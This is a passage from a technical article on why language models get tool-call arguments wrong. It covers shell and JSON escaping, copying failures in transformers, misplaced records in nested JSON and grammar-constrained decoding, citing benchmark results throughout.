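| Wrong value | 18% | 44% |

The model made both of the last two errors when handling a request for 100 results per page in descending order of priority. It sent the number 100 as a string, wrote `priority` where the service expected `Priority`, and wrote `DESC order` instead of `DESC`, all of which a person would understand.

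Both models date from 2024. Some of the errors came from poor tool descriptions. When the researchers added a sample input to each description for one of the services, the share of requests that Mistral-Large handled without error rose from 11% to 76%. The wording of the requests also mattered. Agents made no errors on 92% of the least natural requests, which more or less listed the arguments, but on only 65% of the most natural ones.

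Stronger models now rarely leave out fields or use the wrong types, but wrong values are still common. The broadest comparison is *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026), which gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and asked for the answer as JSON. It used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on text from scanned documents and 115 based on meeting transcripts.

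Every model produced JSON that fitted the schema more than 84% of the time, but no model got more than 80.4% of the individual values right across the three sources combined. The best results were 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. GPT-5.4 fitted the schema in 99.97% of the Wikipedia records and got 82.5% of the values right, but it got every value right in only 49% of the records. The formula from the previous section gives a similar figure, 46%, for four independent values.

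In one meeting record, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35", an error readers can't detect from the output alone.

The scoring is strict, so some values marked wrong are less serious errors than that one. "United States" scores zero where the answer key has "American", and a list in a different order can also score zero. The answer key may also contain errors for about 3% of the Wikipedia records. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum otherwise, which may have lowered some scores.

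Singh and colleagues also checked whether enforcing the schema improved the values. This smaller test used three models and only the meeting transcripts:

| Model | Valid JSON, before and after | Right values, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 95.6% | 23.7%, 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3%, 86.9% | 19.0%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9%, 80.8% | 18.0%, 17.3% |

The values of the two Gemini models seem to improve a little. But an output that doesn't fit the schema scores zero for all its values, so better validity raises the value score automatically. Dividing the value score by the share of valid outputs roughly removes this effect. It gives about 28% before and after for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 25% and 24% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and about 21% both times for GPT-5.4. (It is odd that GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid outputs with the schema enforced, though with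 115 records the drop amounts to about seven outputs.)

In a larger test, *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), models turned 995 email-style messages, such as sick notes and equipment requests, into JSON. The mix of errors differed with model size. With instructions alone, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model (1.5 billion parameters) left out a required field in 37% of its faulty outputs. The 7-billion-parameter version did so in about 1% of its faulty outputs, but 92% of them contained wrong values.

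When the researchers also enforced the schema, the missing fields disappeared, and at least 99.7% of the faulty outputs from every DeepSeek-R1 model contained a wrong value. The larger versions produced slightly more faulty outputs than before. Here too, small differences in wording counted as wrong, but a schema that requires a field doesn't specify the correct value for it.

### Commands inside JSON

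A tool call that contains a shell command has a further problem, because two programs parse the same text by different rules. Here is the running example as a call to a general Bash tool:

```
{
  "name": "bash",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "find /var/log/app -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +7 -print0 | tar --null -czf /backup/app-logs.tar.gz -T -"
  }
}
```

This works because single quotation marks have no special meaning in JSON. The shell would also accept double quotation marks around `*.log`, but in JSON the first one would end the string. The model would have to escape each one with a backslash, as in `\"*.log\"`. If it leaves out the backslashes, the JSON doesn't parse and no command runs.

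Backslashes can cause quieter errors. Suppose the user wants to archive only the logs that contain the word ERROR. The `find` command then needs another test before `-print0`:

```
-exec grep -q '\bERROR\b' {} \;
```

In `grep`, `\b` stands for the edge of a word, and `\;` tells `find` where the `grep` command ends. But JSON also uses the backslash, so the model has to double each one:

```
-exec grep -q '\\bERROR\\b' {} \\;
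```

If the model doubles none of the backslashes, the parser rejects the call, because `\;` isn't a valid escape in JSON. If it doubles only the last one, the call is valid, but `\b` in JSON means the backspace character. `grep` then searches for ERROR between two backspaces and finds nothing, so `find` passes on no names and `tar` writes an empty archive. The schema doesn't catch this, and the shell's `pipefail` option wouldn't either, because `find` doesn't treat a failed test as an error.

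Some agents add a third layer by running each command through `bash -c '...'`. The first single quotation mark around `*.log` then ends the outer quotation, and the second starts a new one. The inner shell therefore receives `*.log` unquoted, which brings back the risk from the first section.

JSON can also be nested inside a shell command, which is common when an agent uses `curl`, a utility that sends requests to web services. If the agent puts the JSON in single quotation marks, an apostrophe in a value such as "the user's laptop" ends the shell's string early. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could save notes for later tasks, and it repeatedly wrote that JSON should go in a temporary file or a script rather than directly in a `curl` command. Evidently, a fairly strong model from 2026 still had this problem often enough to record it.

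A here-document also avoids the quotation marks. The shell reads several lines as plain input until it reaches a closing marker, but the model has to write that marker correctly on a line of its own. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes an agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, that got stuck inside a here-document. The agent identified the problem but kept sending the same key sequence to escape until it ran out of time.

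## Why models miscopy long values

Many parts of a command are already in the request. The running example includes the path `/backup/app-logs.tar.gz`, and other requests might include a customer number, a list of files, or a hash (a fingerprint of a file's contents, written as letters and digits). The model only has to copy these exactly, and it gets plenty of practice at copying in training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training set have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch, though many of these must be common words.

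Models still miscopy values, and the errors are hard to catch because a wrong path is still a string and so passes a type check. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value that fitted the schema. In the runs where no call failed validation after that, 71% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26% for the same tasks without the replacement.

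### Copying by position and by context

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a transformer could use attention heads to copy a string.

Position-based copying finds the first token of the original, then the second, and so on. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most models use, complicates this because it represents how far apart two tokens are, not their absolute positions. Suppose three tokens separate the original from the copy. If the original has 6 tokens, the next one to copy is always 8 places before the latest token in the text. If it has 40 tokens, the distance is 42. An attention head can easily look back a fixed distance,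 but here the distance depends on the length of the original.

In context-based copying, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens it wrote and writes the token that came next. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the mechanism on the sequence `a b c a b`. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of `c` records that it follows `b`. In a later layer, the induction head at the final `b` attends to the position with that record and copies its token, `c`. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works on a random hash as well as on a sentence.

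Elhage and colleagues first identified induction heads in 2021, in a two-layer toy model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the evidence from large models as mainly behavioural. Real copying heads seem to do more than match literal text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares one model's heads with a simple matching rule. In about a tenth of cases, the heads copied from a different place than the rule did and were right, and the words leading up to that place usually didn't match at all.

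### Where context matching loses its place

Suppose a model has to copy `a b c a b d` and has so far written `a b c a b`. The next token should be `d`. What a context match finds in the original depends on how many tokens it uses:

| Tokens matched | Matches in the original | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| `b` | 2 | `c` or `d` |
| `a b` | 2 | `c` or `d` |
| `c a b` | 1 | `d` |

The copy makes an error more likely because it already contains `a b` followed by `c`, so a two-token match finds `c` twice and `d` once. If the model writes `c`, the next matches give `a` and `b`, which returns it to the same choice. This loop could repeat many times.

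A match generally has to be longer than the repeated text to tell its occurrences apart. For example, the paths `/srv/data/run-17/out` and `/srv/data/run-18/out` both fit the recent context after `/srv/data/run-`. If the model is copying a whole list of paths, the tokens before the path show which one comes next. But if the command needs only one of them, the number is a decision token, even though the text around it is copied, because the right choice depends on what the user asked for and can't be settled by literal matching.

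### Strings that repeat

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested whether repetition causes copying errors by giving copying tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. They turned reasoning off for the DeepSeek and Qwen models and set it to low for Gemini.

The first task was to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, each using only two different symbols. Some strings were 95% one symbol. Others were built by repeatedly joining two copies of the string with a random symbol between them, so they contained repeated parts of many sizes. The second task was to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated numbers into a Python list, which mostly means adding brackets. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol or number was right.

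All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Their accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

The numbers in the lists imitated measurements of a regular oscillation and repeated exactly every 2 to 10 values. In such a list, a context match that spans a full cycle always gives the right next number. Tracking how many cycles have passed is harder, so many of the errors were probably lists that ended too early or too late.

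Another test varied repetition while keeping the length at 1,000 letters. The researchers repeated a random block of 4 to 10 letters, then flipped each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all became less accurate as more of the blocks stayed intact. This fits context matching, because nearly every match in a very regular string points to the usual pattern, so a model can easily miss the few irregular letters.

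Wen and colleagues trained a two-layer model to copy binary strings of up to 100 symbols and plotted its attention. The first layer showed signs of both methods. It attended partly to the markers around the original string, which could indicate the model's position, and partly to tokens at a fixed distance, which is typical of context matching. On a string that the model miscopied, the last layer attended to the right token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the markers became fragmented. These maps suggest that the model mixes the two methods, but the model is tiny, and nobody has made the same maps for GPT-5.5.

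The researchers also proved that no one-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five symbols if its position scheme depends only on distances between tokens, as RoPE does. This doesn't explain the failures of large models, which have many layers. A second theorem shows that two layers with RoPE are enough in principle, up to a length that depends on the size of the model's weights. The failures therefore seem to come from what models learn rather than what they can represent.

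Results from the researchers' own models support this. They trained models with 730 million parameters on ordinary text and then on copying lopsided binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. One model used RoPE. Another used 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at each line break. If the original is on one line and the copy on the next, the token to copy is always a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length. These were the shares of exact copies:

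| Position scheme | Test strings | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | lopsided | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE | many repeated parts | 24.7% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 2D-RoPE | lopsided | 100.0% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% |

The RoPE model had learned to copy strings similar in kind and length to those in its training data, but it copied longer strings and strings with more repetition poorly.

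Besides position, part of the problem may lie in a model's output layer, which has to express every choice as scores over the whole vocabulary. Godey and Artzi, who make this argument, added a component that points directly at an earlier token, and their models then did better on many tasks, including ones that involve a lot of copying.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Wen and colleagues ran their tests, but there seem to be no published results for them on these tasks.

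### Knowing when to stop

In *Copying Under Repetition*, published in October 2026, Guo, Yang and colleagues still tested the earlier generation of models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5). The models had to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of runs averaging about 100 letters, and some were a single letter repeated throughout.

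The models copied random strings almost perfectly but made large errors on long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 `b`s with its reasoning off, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984. It probably stopped because it reached its output limit of 20,000 tokens, since 79,984 `b`s would take 19,996 tokens if each token held four, as OpenAI's do. It stopped too early on another 300-letter run and returned nothing for a third. In total, Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 strings of long runs, but for none of the random strings.

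When a model copies a string of identical letters, choosing the next letter is trivial because there is only one candidate. The only difficulty is choosing when to end the output, because the recent text looks the same after 299 `b`s as after 300.

On strings of 2,000 identical letters, one of the small models that Guo and colleagues trained predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end of the string, so its exact-match score was zero.

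The paper also proves that some transformers must fail in this way, even with wider layers. The proof relies on computers storing rounded numbers. When an attention head adds up contributions from more and more identical tokens, the rounded total eventually stops changing. Once that has happened in every layer, another `b` doesn't change the scores for the next token. A model that correctly writes the last `b` will then write another, and continue until it reaches its length limit.

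This impossibility proof covers only models whose sole information about position is an adjustment to attention that becomes constant beyond some distance. These include models with no position scheme and models with certain versions of the ALiBi scheme, but not models that use RoPE. The proof also assumes a particular order of addition and a saturation point that is small compared with the longest string the model should handle. The large models' overruns look like the ones in the proof, but they may have another cause.

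RoPE models can fail on the same strings. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models on data that included strings of one repeated letter, up to 2,000 letters long. Close to that length, the RoPE version copied 97% of random strings but only 26% of repeated-letter ones, and results varied widely between training runs.

A two-layer model with a different position scheme copied all of them. Its first layer could record the distance from the start of the string as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. These four remainders uniquely identify every distance up to 5,005, the product of the four numbers. The model copied 98% of random strings between 2,008 and 5,000 letters long, well beyond its training lengths. At 5,008 letters its accuracy was below 1%, which is strong evidence that it was copying by position.

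Models also stop copying too early in ordinary text. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to extract a laboratory procedure from an article. It stopped after the first sentence, apparently because the full stop looked like a natural end. In a command, a model could similarly drop `.gz` from `/backup/app-logs.tar.gz`, since `/backup/app-logs.tar` is also a plausible path.

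### Long lists of numbers in code

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026), Haque, Gupta and colleagues used a task closer to everyday programming. They gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked for Python code containing all of them. One version of the prompt asked only for a variable for each number, and the other also asked for code to add them up. A run counted as perfect if every number appeared somewhere in the output, digit for digit.

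With 100 numbers, 44% of runs were perfect under the first prompt and 39% under the second. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. The average share of numbers copied fell from 63% with 100 numbers to 16% with 300 and 7% with 500.

A length limit may explain much of this apparent collapse in copying ability. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, was perfect in all of its roughly 200 runs with 100 numbers. If errors were independent and equally likely for every number, at least 95% of its runs with 300 numbers should have been perfect too. But its best run with 300 numbers contained only 269 of them, and its best run with 500 contained 271. The similar totals suggest that something cut the output off at about 270 numbers.

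Haque and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and can't rule it out because they didn't analyse the raw outputs. A limit on output length wouldn't easily explain another result, though: 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500 contained none of the numbers at all. (If the software had also cut the prompt short, the models might never have seen the full request.)

This objection applies less to the results with 100 numbers, where larger models were not consistently more accurate. Llama 3.2 3B was perfect in 94.5% of its runs, while six models, including DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with 236 billion parameters, had no perfect runs. The test did not include the strongest commercial models.

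### How far real arguments resemble these tests

A single hash should be among the easier values for context matching. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, each one of 16 possible digits or letters. A random hash has about a 63% chance of containing no repeated three-character sequence, so even a short match is usually unique. A binary string has only eight possible three-symbol sequences, so any string of more than ten symbols must repeat one. The near-perfect results on random letters are therefore a better guide than the binary tests to how strong models handle a hash.

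Small models are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues measured how often three of them reproduced realistic material exactly:

| Model | Contract clauses | Scientific passages | Python code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 68% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Ministral-8B | 19% | 41% | 96% | 43% |

The keys imitated the long strings that OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, uses to identify users. In one key, a model changed `IPv` to `Ipv` but copied everything around it correctly. At that token, the right continuation's logit was only slightly below the wrong one's. For most correctly copied tokens, the right continuation's logit was well above that of any alternative, and the errors clustered where this gap was close to zero.

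The low scores for contracts are probably weaker evidence of copying errors, because the model also had to find the right clauses and put them into JSON. After training on examples of the task, all three models scored at least 90%. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored only 56% without that training.

Zhang and colleagues found that a form of constrained decoding that allowed only continuations consistent with the source text did no better on average than ordinary decoding. It scored zero on contracts, because text inside JSON can't always match the original character for character. Their own method adds small trained components that decide when to copy and check where to stop. It raised the average score of the three models from 52% to 70%.

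Long runs of one character are rare in commands. Identifiers padded with zeros contain only short runs, far below 300 characters. The main exception is binary data written as Base64 text, where a stretch of zero bytes becomes a long run of the letter `A`.

Shared prefixes, by contrast, are common, and lists of files may be the closest everyday match to the periodic strings. For example, a month of logs might have names like `app-2026-11-01.log`, with the file for the 14th missing. Each name repeats most of the one before, so the local pattern strongly favors 14 after 13, but a correct copy skips to 15. If the model writes the missing name, the command is still valid, and the mistake appears only when `tar` or another program looks for the file. The model can avoid copying the list by using a pattern such as `app-2026-11-*.log`, or by referring to a stored value by a short name if the software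 allows it.

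## Why records and brackets end up in the wrong place

In a nested output, a model can copy every value correctly and still fail by putting one in the wrong part of the structure. Suppose a tool call sets up backups for two servers, each running one or more applications:

```
{"servers": {
  "web1": {"apps": {
    "shop": {"min_age_days": 8, "output": "/backup/a.tar.gz"},
    "blog": {"min_age_days": 30, "output": "/backup/b.tar.gz"}
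  }},
  "web2": {"apps": {
    "shop": {"min_age_days": 14, "output": "/backup/c.tar.gz"}
  }}
}}
```

Each pair of braces is a container. After the settings for `blog`, four containers are still open, and the model has to close exactly two of them before it starts `web2`. If it closes three, `web2` ends up next to `servers` at the top level. If it closes one, `web2` ends up inside `web1`, and if it closes none, `web2` becomes a third application on `web1`. All of these mistakes can still produce valid JSON if the model adjusts the number of closing braces at the end.

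The model also has to put each item under the right parent. Both servers have an application called `shop`, so the name alone doesn't determine where the 14-day setting belongs.

### Counting brackets

Small, older models have trouble counting closing parentheses. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of up to 7 billion parameters unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(str(123`. The models' vocabularies have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so a model chooses the number in one step. Every model was always right when the line needed one or two, but most did badly on three and four.

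One study found that many components inside a model favor different answers, and that unreliable ones can outweigh reliable ones. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b picked the right number almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy. Amplifying the most reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%.

Newer models rarely leave JSON braces unbalanced in short outputs. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and all their JSON parsed, even with five or more levels of nesting. The same models did much worse when the opening and closing marks were identical. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every time they had to put triple quotation marks inside a triple-quoted Python string. Shell quotation marks have the same ambiguity, but Lee and Kang didn't test them.

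But JSON that parses can still have `web2` in any of the wrong places above.

### Values kept but misplaced

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, tested placement separately from reading and reasoning. In their task, JSONPlacement, a model has to rearrange a flat list of records into nested JSON. Identifiers such as a customer, an order and a shipment determine each record's place, and each record also has four values to copy, such as a city and a street. The prompt supplies all the values, the rules and an example of the structure. A simple program could do the task, so every input has exactly one right answer.

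The main tests used 48 records in random order, which gives 192 values to place. The researchers built 24 inputs for each of three structures. The "original" and "deep" structures both have five levels of identifiers, but they branch differently. The "shallow" one has two levels. The six models were all open, and the researchers turned reasoning off where the model had such a setting:

| Model | Values kept, original | Values in the right place, original | Fully correct, original | Fully correct, shallow | Fully correct, deep |
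|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 86.0% | 53.1% | 0 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.6% | 83.5% | 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 20 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.2% | 53.4% | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.8% | 66.5% | 0 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

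Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. On a test that only checked whether the values appeared somewhere in the output, it would have scored almost as high as models more than twice its size.

The gap between values kept and values placed correctly widened as the list grew. With 16 records, the smaller models placed nearly all the values they kept and got 10 to 20 of the 24 outputs fully right. With 32 records, they still kept over 91% of the values but placed only 74% to 83% correctly, and none got more than 7 outputs fully right.

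Zhang and colleagues warn that results don't always get worse as the number of records grows. Ministral placed more values correctly with 48 records than with 32. They also expected the two largest models to get steadily worse from 48 to 64 to 96 records, but Qwen3.5 27B got 23, then 18, then 19 outputs right. Each length used different records, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

### Two ways to misplace a record

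The first kind of error puts a record under another valid parent. In the backup example, the settings for `shop` on `web2` might appear on `web1`:

```
"web1": {"apps": {
  "shop": {"min_age_days": 14, "output": "/backup/c.tar.gz"}
}}
```

The structure is fine, but the software would now back up the wrong server's files to that archive.

These mix-ups mostly involve places with similar identifiers. When a record was missing from an output, another record often appeared in its position (91% of the time for Qwen3.5 9B and 49% for Gemma 4 12B). The two records differed in only one identifier in about 90% of these cases, compared with about 12% expected from random replacement.

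To test whether the similarity mattered, the researchers gave every group its own identifier, so that no order or shipment number appeared under two parents. On the original structure, Qwen3.5 9B then put 8 records under a valid but wrong parent, down from 111, and Ministral put 36, down from 91. Few outputs became fully correct, though, because other errors remained.

This pattern resembles the copying errors in the previous section, where a short stretch of context matches several places in the original. It fits less well with another possible explanation, that models lose track of the records' positions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models partly use position in a list to track which items belong together, and that this signal is less precise in the middle. That imprecision should make models mix up neighbouring records, but in JSONPlacement, the records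 that replaced missing ones were no more likely than chance to be close to them in the input, and records near the start of the input went missing most often.

The second kind of error breaks the structure itself. A model can close a container too early, which puts `web2` outside `servers`:

```
{"servers": {
  "web1": {"apps": { ... }}
 },
 "web2": {"apps": { ... }}
}
```

Or it can leave one open, which puts `web2` inside `web1`:

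```
{"servers": {
  "web1": {"apps": { ... },
    "web2": {"apps": { ... }}
  }
}}
```

Only Gemma 4 12B closed containers too early, while Ministral tended to leave them open.

Early closure probably explains Gemma's 53.4%. The original structure has two top-level groups of 24 records, so one extra brace after the first group misplaces the entire second group. In a later test, 14 of Gemma's outputs closed a container too early, and 336 records fell outside the intended structure, exactly 24 per output. Gemma may therefore have made only about one mistake in a typical output, which misplaced half the values.

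Across both kinds of error, records nearly always moved as a unit. The researchers could trace 80.8% of the misplaced values to a single source and destination, and 98.6% of those had moved with the rest of their record. A single brace error can displace a whole group, which accounts for many of the 6,293 moves. But 1,485 of the moved records landed in another valid place. If each field had moved independently, the researchers would have expected a whole record to move less than once in the data set.

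The model seems to set a record's place once, then put the record's values there. Asking the two models tested to check each record's full set of identifiers before writing didn't significantly improve placement.

### Sorting the input and writing full paths

Zhang and colleagues suspected that records went under the wrong parent because the model had to gather each group from all over a shuffled list. Sorting the input into the order of the output should then prevent this error. They also suspected that brackets went wrong because the model had to keep containers open across many records. Their remedy was to have the model write each record separately, with its full path as the key:

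```
{
  "/servers/web1/apps/shop": {"min_age_days": 8, "output": "/backup/a.tar.gz"},
  "/servers/web1/apps/blog": {"min_age_days": 30, "output": "/backup/b.tar.gz"},
  "/servers/web2/apps/shop": {"min_age_days": 14, "output": "/backup/c.tar.gz"}
}
```

The model still has to work out each path, but a program can then build the nested version.

The researchers wrote down their predictions before generating new inputs, 24 for the original structure and 24 for the deep one. This table combines the two structures. The last three columns count records, out of at most 2,304 per row:

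| Model | Change | Fully correct outputs | Under a wrong valid parent | Outside the structure | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | none | 0 of 48 | 232 | 3 | 396 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | sorted input | 47 of 48 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | full paths | 0 of 48 | 191 | 0 | 207 |
| Gemma 4 12B | none | 3 of 48 | 91 | 480 | 200 |
| Gemma 4 12B | sorted input | 10 of 48 | 0 | 888 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | full paths | 13 of 48 | 90 | 23 | 112 |
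| Ministral 3 8B | none | 0 of 48 | 288 | 273 | 193 |
| Ministral 3 8B | sorted input | 19 of 48 | 0 | 816 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | full paths | 0 of 48 | 249 | 2 | 132 |

Sorting almost eliminated wrong parents and missing records but did not reduce bracket errors, which increased for Gemma and Ministral. Using full paths had roughly the opposite effect. With both changes, all three models got 24 of 24 outputs right on both structures.

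A further test supports the explanation that sorting helps because it leaves the model less regrouping to do. When the researchers sorted the list and then shuffled it within blocks of eight records, Qwen3.5 9B got 10 of 24 outputs right, compared with none for a fully shuffled list and all 24 for a sorted one.

The reason why full paths help is less certain. They remove most of the nesting, but they also repeat the identifiers next to every record and make the output longer. For Gemma on the deep structure with sorted input, the median length rose from 3,805 to 4,858 tokens. With shuffled input, 18 of the 144 full-path outputs ran into the length limit. (The record counts in the table leave these out, which makes the full-path rows look slightly better than they should.)

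The larger models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, made no bracket errors on the original structure, and sorting the input was enough by itself for each to get all 72 outputs right across the three lengths. Full paths alone reduced Qwen's correct outputs from 60 to 53.

The results also held on real data. On 48 tasks built from records of atoms in proteins, sorting brought Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B to 48 correct outputs each, and both changes together did the same for Ministral. Without any changes, Ministral had put 1,992 of these records outside the structure because it used each atom's serial number as the key instead of the atom's name, not because of bracket errors.

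Sorting requires knowing the identifiers in advance, and a program could build the JSON from a clean list of them. The task is harder when a model has to read a document and work out what belongs where as it writes, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their remedies help in that case. There also seem to be no published JSONPlacement results for the strongest commercial models.

### Fixing the shape with a grammar

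Constrained decoding offers another way to prevent bracket errors, because it can block any brace that would break the required structure. Zhang and colleagues wrote a grammar that fixed the nesting, the names of the containers and the format of the identifiers. It didn't specify which record went where. They sorted the input so that mostly bracket errors would remain, and again used 24 new inputs for each structure:

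| Constraint | Ministral, original | Ministral, deep | Gemma 4 12B, original | Gemma 4 12B, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| any valid JSON | 22 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| shape of the structure | 24 | 24 | 11 | 1 |
| shape and number of top-level groups | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Requiring valid JSON made almost no difference, since the faulty outputs were already valid. The grammar for the shape cured Ministral completely.

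With the grammar, Gemma stopped closing containers too early, but it left out a top-level group in 13 outputs on the original structure and 23 on the deep one. Of the 14 outputs on the original structure that had closed a container early without the grammar, 13 lacked a group with it. Gemma apparently treated the structure as finished after the first group. Without the grammar, it closed `servers` and then wrote the second group in the wrong place. With the grammar, it couldn't write anything there, so it stopped.

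The constrained output is arguably worse for a user, because it fits the required shape but has lost half the data. The unconstrained output had all the records, and a program could probably have moved the stray group back. Gemma got every output right only when the grammar also required exactly two top-level groups, and a developer doesn't always know the number of groups beforehand.

### Whether depth itself is the problem

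The two-level structure in JSONPlacement was much easier than the five-level ones, but Zhang and colleagues don't attribute this to depth alone, because the structures also branch differently.

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma et al., 2026), a study from Apple, measured how often models' JSON matched schemas of different depths when the models extracted information from images such as screenshots, charts and scanned documents. The JSON from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 95% valid even beyond a depth of six. Validity fell sharply for small models, by around 40% for one with 4 billion parameters.

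Accuracy on the values also declined with depth for every model. Over the whole test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output was valid 98% of the time but fully correct only 19% of the time, even when small differences were allowed. Some of those errors came from misreading the image rather than putting values in the wrong place. But when Apple's researchers trained a small model on mostly shallow schemas, it often extracted the correct information and then wrote it in a structure that was too flat.

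Other features of a schema can matter more than its depth. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, turned PDF documents into JSON. The deepest schema, which had six levels and covered sports results, had the highest share of valid outputs, at 27 of 30. No model produced a valid output for a financial report schema that had only four levels but 369 fields. The sports schema repeats the same pattern many times, which probably makes its brackets easier to predict.

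*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of nesting in tool calls. The study kept the tasks and available actions the same and changed only how a model had to write its calls. One change merged all the functions in an area into a single tool, which took either flat or nested arguments. The Qwen3.5 models' completion rates fell by less than 7 percentage points from the original tools when the arguments were flat. With nested arguments, these models completed 20% to 25% of the tasks, and completion rates for all nine open models fell by between 19 and 73 points.

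Stronger models can get the nesting right and still put the wrong value in it. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined failed calls to cloud-networking services by seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema. One of the services takes a list of filters, each with its own list of values. A constrained decoder can enforce both sets of brackets, but the model still has to put each value in the right filter.

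## How a grammar restricts the next token

Constrained decoding leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts the logits just before the software picks a token. Each step goes like this:

1. The software keeps a parser state, a record of how far the output has got in the grammar.
2. From that state, it finds every token that could come next in a well-formed output.
3. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity.
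4. It applies the softmax, which gives the blocked tokens a probability of zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token by greedy choice or sampling.
6. It appends the token, updates the parser state and has the model score the vocabulary again.

If $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one, the new probability of token $i$ is

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

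The list of ones and zeros is called the token mask. It also includes an entry for the token that ends the output, so the model can stop only where the output is complete.

Suppose a model has written the running example as far as `-mtime` and a space, and the grammar requires a whole number with an optional sign. With invented logits and a vocabulary of five tokens, the mask has this effect:

| Next token | Logit | Probability before | Probability after |
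|---|---|---|---|
| `eight` | 5.0 | 61% | blocked |
| `+7` | 4.0 | 22% | 67% |
| `-7` | 3.0 | 8% | 24% |
| `>` | 2.5 | 5% | blocked |
| `+` | 2.0 | 3% | 9% |

Greedy decoding would have picked `eight` without the mask, and now it picks `+7`. Masking never changes the ratio between two allowed tokens, so `+7` is still 2.7 times as likely as `-7`. If this model had scored `-7` higher than `+7`, the grammar would have allowed it, and the command would have archived the wrong logs. The sign is therefore still a decision token, although the model now has fewer ways to get it wrong.

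### Automata for patterns, stacks for nesting

A signed number is a regular pattern, which means that a finite automaton can recognise it. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. This one needs three:

| State | Next character is a sign | Next character is a digit | Next character is a space |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of the value | go to "after the sign" | go to "in the number" | blocked |
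| after the sign | blocked | go to "in the number" | blocked |
| in the number | blocked | stay | the value ends |

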